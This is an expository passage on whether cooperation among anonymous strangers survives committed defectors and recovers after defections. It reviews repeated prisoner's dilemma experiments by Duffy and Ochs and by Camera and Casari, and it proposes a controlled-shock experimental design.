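According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, cooperation in Dilmé's model of copying and forgiving survives a small share of committed defectors. That share has to be very small in a large community, as the trading version shows.

Suppose 100 very patient traders each pay 1 to cooperate, which is worth 3 to the partner. Without committed defectors, they forgive about 2% of defections. Now suppose everyone knows that exactly one trader always defects. A defection passed to this trader goes no further, because the trader would have defected anyway. Offenders are therefore less likely to suffer from their own defections, and the others can forgive only about 1% without losing the deterrent. If x is the share of the other 99 who defect, then

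x(t+1) = 0.99[1/99 + (98/99)x(t)],

which settles at 50%. After a further shock, the excess still halves every 34 periods or so, but the rate returns to 50% instead of zero.

With two committed defectors, the traders cannot forgive at all, and everyone ends up defecting. These results are nearly the same for 100 traders and for a million, because the forgiveness probability has to shrink as the community grows. If cooperation were worth 11 to the partner instead of 3, it would take ten committed defectors to end cooperation. The norm can therefore survive a limited number of committed defectors but not a fixed percentage of a growing population, as we would expect from the theorem on anonymous players.

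## Do groups in experiments recover after defections?

Economists have tested community enforcement by paying people to play the prisoner's dilemma with changing, anonymous partners. After each period, a computer decides at random whether the game continues. For a risk-neutral player, a 90% chance of continuing has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9. The main experiments did not impose a shock on groups that were already cooperating, so most of the evidence on recovery comes from defections that participants chose themselves.

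### How much do strangers cooperate?

Duffy and Ochs ran 28 sessions with 344 students. Partners earned 20 cents each if both cooperated and 10 cents each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 cents and the partner nothing. Games lasted ten rounds on average, and a session had about ten games. In some sessions two people stayed together for a whole game, while in others the computer re-paired everyone in the room each round.

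In sessions with 14 people, 48% cooperated in the first round under fixed pairing and 43% under random pairing. Over the session, cooperation rose in fixed pairs and almost disappeared under random pairing. Groups of six cooperated no more than groups of 14, although the effects of a defection should reach the defector sooner in a smaller group.

Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, found much more cooperation in groups of four. Two players earned 25 points each if both cooperated and 10 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 30 and the partner 5. Games lasted 20 periods on average. Each person played five games and never met anyone from an earlier group.

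The table compares the two experiments, with payoffs converted to the usual g and l. The first two rows are from Duffy and Ochs, and the rest are from Camera and Casari.

| Group | Chance of continuing | g and l | What players saw | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairs | 90% | 1 | Own partner's choices | 46% in the first half of the session, 63% in the second |
| 14 strangers | 90% | 1 | Own partner's choice | 10.5% in the first half, 4.5% in the second |
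| 4 strangers | 95% | 1/3 | Own partner's choice | 55% in the first two games, 67% in the last two |
| 14 strangers | 95% | 1/3 | Own partner's choice | 24% in a single game |
| 4 strangers | 95% | 1/3 | Everyone's choices, without identities | 59% |
| 4 strangers | 95% | 1/3 | Own partner's choice, with an option to pay to punish | 74% |
| 4 people with ID numbers | 95% | 1/3 | Everyone's choices and identities | 82% |

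Full cooperation was an equilibrium in all these games, but the groups differed widely in how close they came to it. Camera and Casari also cite an experiment by Schwartz, Young and Zvinakis (2000) with groups of 10 to 14, in which cooperation fell from 25% in the first two games to 11% in the last three.

Group size had a similar effect in a helping game like Dilmé's. A helper gave up 6 points and the receiver gained 12, the game continued with probability 93%, and players could see defections in other matches but not who was responsible (Camera and Gioffré 2022, *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*). *Money and trust among strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni 2013) reports that participants helped 71% of the time in pairs but only 28% in groups of 32, although full cooperation was possible in every group size.

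### Do people pass a defection on?

Camera and Casari estimated that, in groups of four whose members saw only their own matches, people were 43 to 52 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the five periods after a partner defected, and 55 points less likely after that. People therefore did respond to defection by defecting themselves, though not every time.

Part of this drop may be a response to new defections, because someone who has met one defector in a group of four is likely to meet the same person again. The estimate does not separate a lasting reaction to one defection from reactions to several.

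Individual choices also fit the contagious strategy poorly. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, found that people used many different strategies and did not get better with experience at coordinating on cooperative ones. An earlier version, *Cooperative Strategies in Groups of Strangers*, reports that the contagious strategy describes average behaviour well but not individual behaviour.

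In *Strategies of cooperation and punishment among students and clerical workers*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari estimated how many people used each of twelve strategies. Among students in groups of four, 24% always defected, 18% always cooperated and only 6% followed the contagious strategy. Most of the others either waited for two or three defections before responding or went back to cooperating after a while. Only about 20% of students used a strategy that responds to a single defection in the next period.

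If these shares are roughly right, a single mistake by a cooperator would usually not lead others to defect. People who defect in every period are more disruptive, because even those who would overlook one defection eventually stop cooperating. If these students were randomly put into groups of four, about two thirds of the groups would include at least one person who always defected. Among clerical workers at the same university, 37% always defected, and overall cooperation was about 16 points lower than among the students.

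Duffy and Xie removed the uncertainty about other people's strategies by having each participant play in a community with 11 robots that they knew followed the contagious strategy. After each round, the game had a 75% chance of continuing. Starting a contagion was profitable when players met in pairs, but not when they met in groups of six, because it spread faster. Participants who had not yet seen or committed a defection cooperated 57% of the time in pairs and 86% in groups of six. Once they had, they defected 94% of the time in pairs and 74% in groups of six, a difference that was not statistically significant.

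The experiment had only 22 participants, but it suggests that people respond sensibly to contagion when they know it will happen. It cannot show whether a community recovers, because the robots never resumed cooperating after a defection.

### Does cooperation return within the same game?

Camera and Casari report that when a group of four had one defector, the number of defectors rose to two or more in the next period only about a quarter of the time. It stayed at one in 58% of cases and fell to zero in 16%. Under the contagious strategy, it would always rise.

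Small groups sometimes recovered from a single defection, but they were more likely to get worse. Groups with one defector went to two defectors about five times for every three times they returned to full cooperation. When everyone had defected, somebody tried cooperating in the next period about 29% of the time, but a lone cooperator was slightly more likely to give up than to be joined by a second.

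Most groups settled into a mix of cooperation and defection. All four players cooperated in 28% of periods, all four defected in 14%, and some cooperated while others defected in the remaining 58%. These figures combine all the groups, so a group that stays at one defector may contain one person who always defects and three who tolerate it.

Cooperation fell further in larger groups. In Camera and Casari's groups of 14, 55% of people cooperated in the first period, but cooperation averaged 24% over the whole game. These groups played just one game, so the fall happened without any restart.

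Evidence from Duffy and Ochs helps explain why cooperation stays low. In each of three sessions, they asked 14 people how many of the other 13 would have to cooperate before they would cooperate themselves in a single round. Depending on the session, 21% to 50% said they would never cooperate. Among the rest, the median answer was eight. Only about a quarter of all participants cooperated in the round itself.

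Participants then played repeated games and predicted before each round how many others would cooperate. More than three quarters of their choices matched what their stated thresholds and these predictions implied. As in Granovetter's model of riots, people were waiting for others to act first. A typical conditional cooperator would start cooperating again only after expecting about eight others to cooperate, so one or two people trying to restart cooperation would have little effect.

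The cooperation rate also fell in fixed pairs, by a little over 10 points between the first and last rounds of a game. Duffy and Ochs attribute this to a few persistent defectors whose partners stopped cooperating.

### New games and new rules

When cooperation rises at the start of a new game, the experimenter has caused the restart, so the rise does not show that a group can recover by itself. Duffy and Ochs saw such jumps under random pairing even when the same participants were only told that another game was beginning.

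In Camera and Casari's experiment, people joined a new group for each new game. In groups whose members saw only their own matches, 74% of people cooperated in the first period, compared with an average of 60% over whole games. The higher initial rate could be a response to the fresh start, the new partners or both. The higher cooperation in later games shows that people learned between games, not that any group recovered from defections.

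Camera and Casari's participants, like Duffy and Ochs's, all saw the same random draw each period and could have used it to coordinate an amnesty. But there was no general return to cooperation more than five periods after a defection, so it seems they did not.

Duffy and Ochs also changed the pairing rule without warning in the middle of four sessions. Cooperation collapsed when they switched people from fixed pairs to random pairing, and rose immediately when they did the reverse. The new rule stayed in force, so this was not a temporary shock, but it does show that a group with a history of defection can still cooperate once the incentives and expectations change.

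### Information, punishment and money

More information helped most when it identified who had defected. Duffy and Ochs showed some participants their partner's previous choice and others the average payoff in their partner's previous match. Cooperation averaged below 20% in both cases, although it did not fall significantly during the session.

Camera and Casari showed some groups of four everyone's choices but not who made them. People reacted less to a defection elsewhere in the group than to one by their own partner, and average cooperation did not improve. When players had ID numbers, people who had met a defector became about 40 percentage points less likely to cooperate with that person, but treated others almost as before. Cooperation with the defector still did not recover, but the loss was mostly limited to that pair, and the group cooperated 82% of the time.

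In another version, players could pay 5 points to reduce their partner's payoff by 10. Cooperators did this 58% of the time when a partner defected. In the next period, 76% of those who had punished cooperated, compared with 47% of those who had not. Punishing may have replaced defecting against the next partner, though more cooperative people may also have been more willing to punish.

This option seems to have prevented breakdowns more than it repaired them. Full cooperation continued into the next period 92% of the time, compared with 86% in groups without the option. But once there was a single defector, groups returned to full cooperation about equally often, 18% of the time with the option and 16% without it. Bigoni and colleagues estimate that the option also reduced the share of students who always defected, from 24% to 8%. This would cut the proportion of randomly formed groups of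 four with at least one such student from about two thirds to 28%.

In the helping game, tokens with no value of their own prevented the decline in larger groups. People could exchange them for help, so a helper did not have to trust that strangers would return the favour later. Bigoni, Camera and Casari found a similar pattern in *Partners or Strangers?*, where participants could choose between partnerships and larger groups with higher possible payoffs. Cooperation among strangers collapsed unless a stable system of monetary exchange emerged. Money may therefore support cooperation without people having to punish and later forgive one another.

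Some groups may also manage without such devices if enough of their members are slow to defect. According to Decision Science News, Mao, Dworkin, Suri and Watts concluded in a 2017 study that a closed population can sustain cooperation if it has enough of these "resilient cooperators". Their games had a known end, so the incentives differed from those in the experiments with random endings.

Neither Duffy and Ochs nor Camera and Casari let participants talk to each other, so their experiments do not test whether gossip helps a community isolate offenders or whether an agreement to start again would restore cooperation.

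### How to test stability directly

Defections that participants choose are a poor substitute for a controlled shock, because a group in which someone defects early is more likely to contain a persistent defector than one in which everyone cooperates. If cooperation later stays low, the cause may be the group's members rather than the first defection.

Small groups also rule out small shocks. One defection is a shock of 25% in a group of four and 7% in a group of 14. Groups of this size therefore provide little evidence about local stability.

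Cooperation can also decline without contagion. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) found that many people want to contribute somewhat less to a shared good than others do. If everyone gave 90% of the previous average, contributions would fall by more than half in seven rounds without anyone triggering a punishment. Participants also learn about the game and each other as they play, whereas the theory holds the population strategy fixed.

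Camera and Casari's data are public, so researchers could follow each group from its first defection until cooperation returned or the game ended. This would describe recovery in more detail but would not solve the problem that groups with early defections differ from the others.

A direct test would need a controlled shock. Groups of about 40 would first play until their deviation rate had settled. Then, in randomly chosen groups, the computer would change some players' choices to D for one period, after which everyone would choose freely again. The other groups would continue without interruption. All groups would get the same instructions, which would say that the computer might occasionally change choices, but not when.

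Experimenters would vary how many players defect in the shock, from one to the whole group, and compare the deviation rates of shocked and unshocked groups in every later period. If the norm is locally stable, the difference after a one-player shock should remain small and then disappear. Larger shocks would show whether there is a tipping point. Strong global stability would require the difference to disappear even after everyone had defected. The rates in each period would also show whether the norm kept defection from spreading or recovered only after it had spread to everyone.

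The games would have to be long enough for a slow recovery to be visible. With a 95% chance of continuing after each period, only about 8% of games reach period 50. Experimenters could instead have everyone play blocks of 50 periods, reveal only at the end of each block whether the game had already ended, and not pay for any periods after it ended.

Robot players could help separate the effect of the norm from the effect of people learning or abandoning it. If every player were a robot following a known norm, the rate of deviation after a shock would depend only on that norm and chance. Duffy and Xie suggest gradually replacing robots with people to find out how many robots a community needs for its human players to learn to cooperate. Repeating the same shock at each step would show how many robots people can replace before recovery slows or stops.
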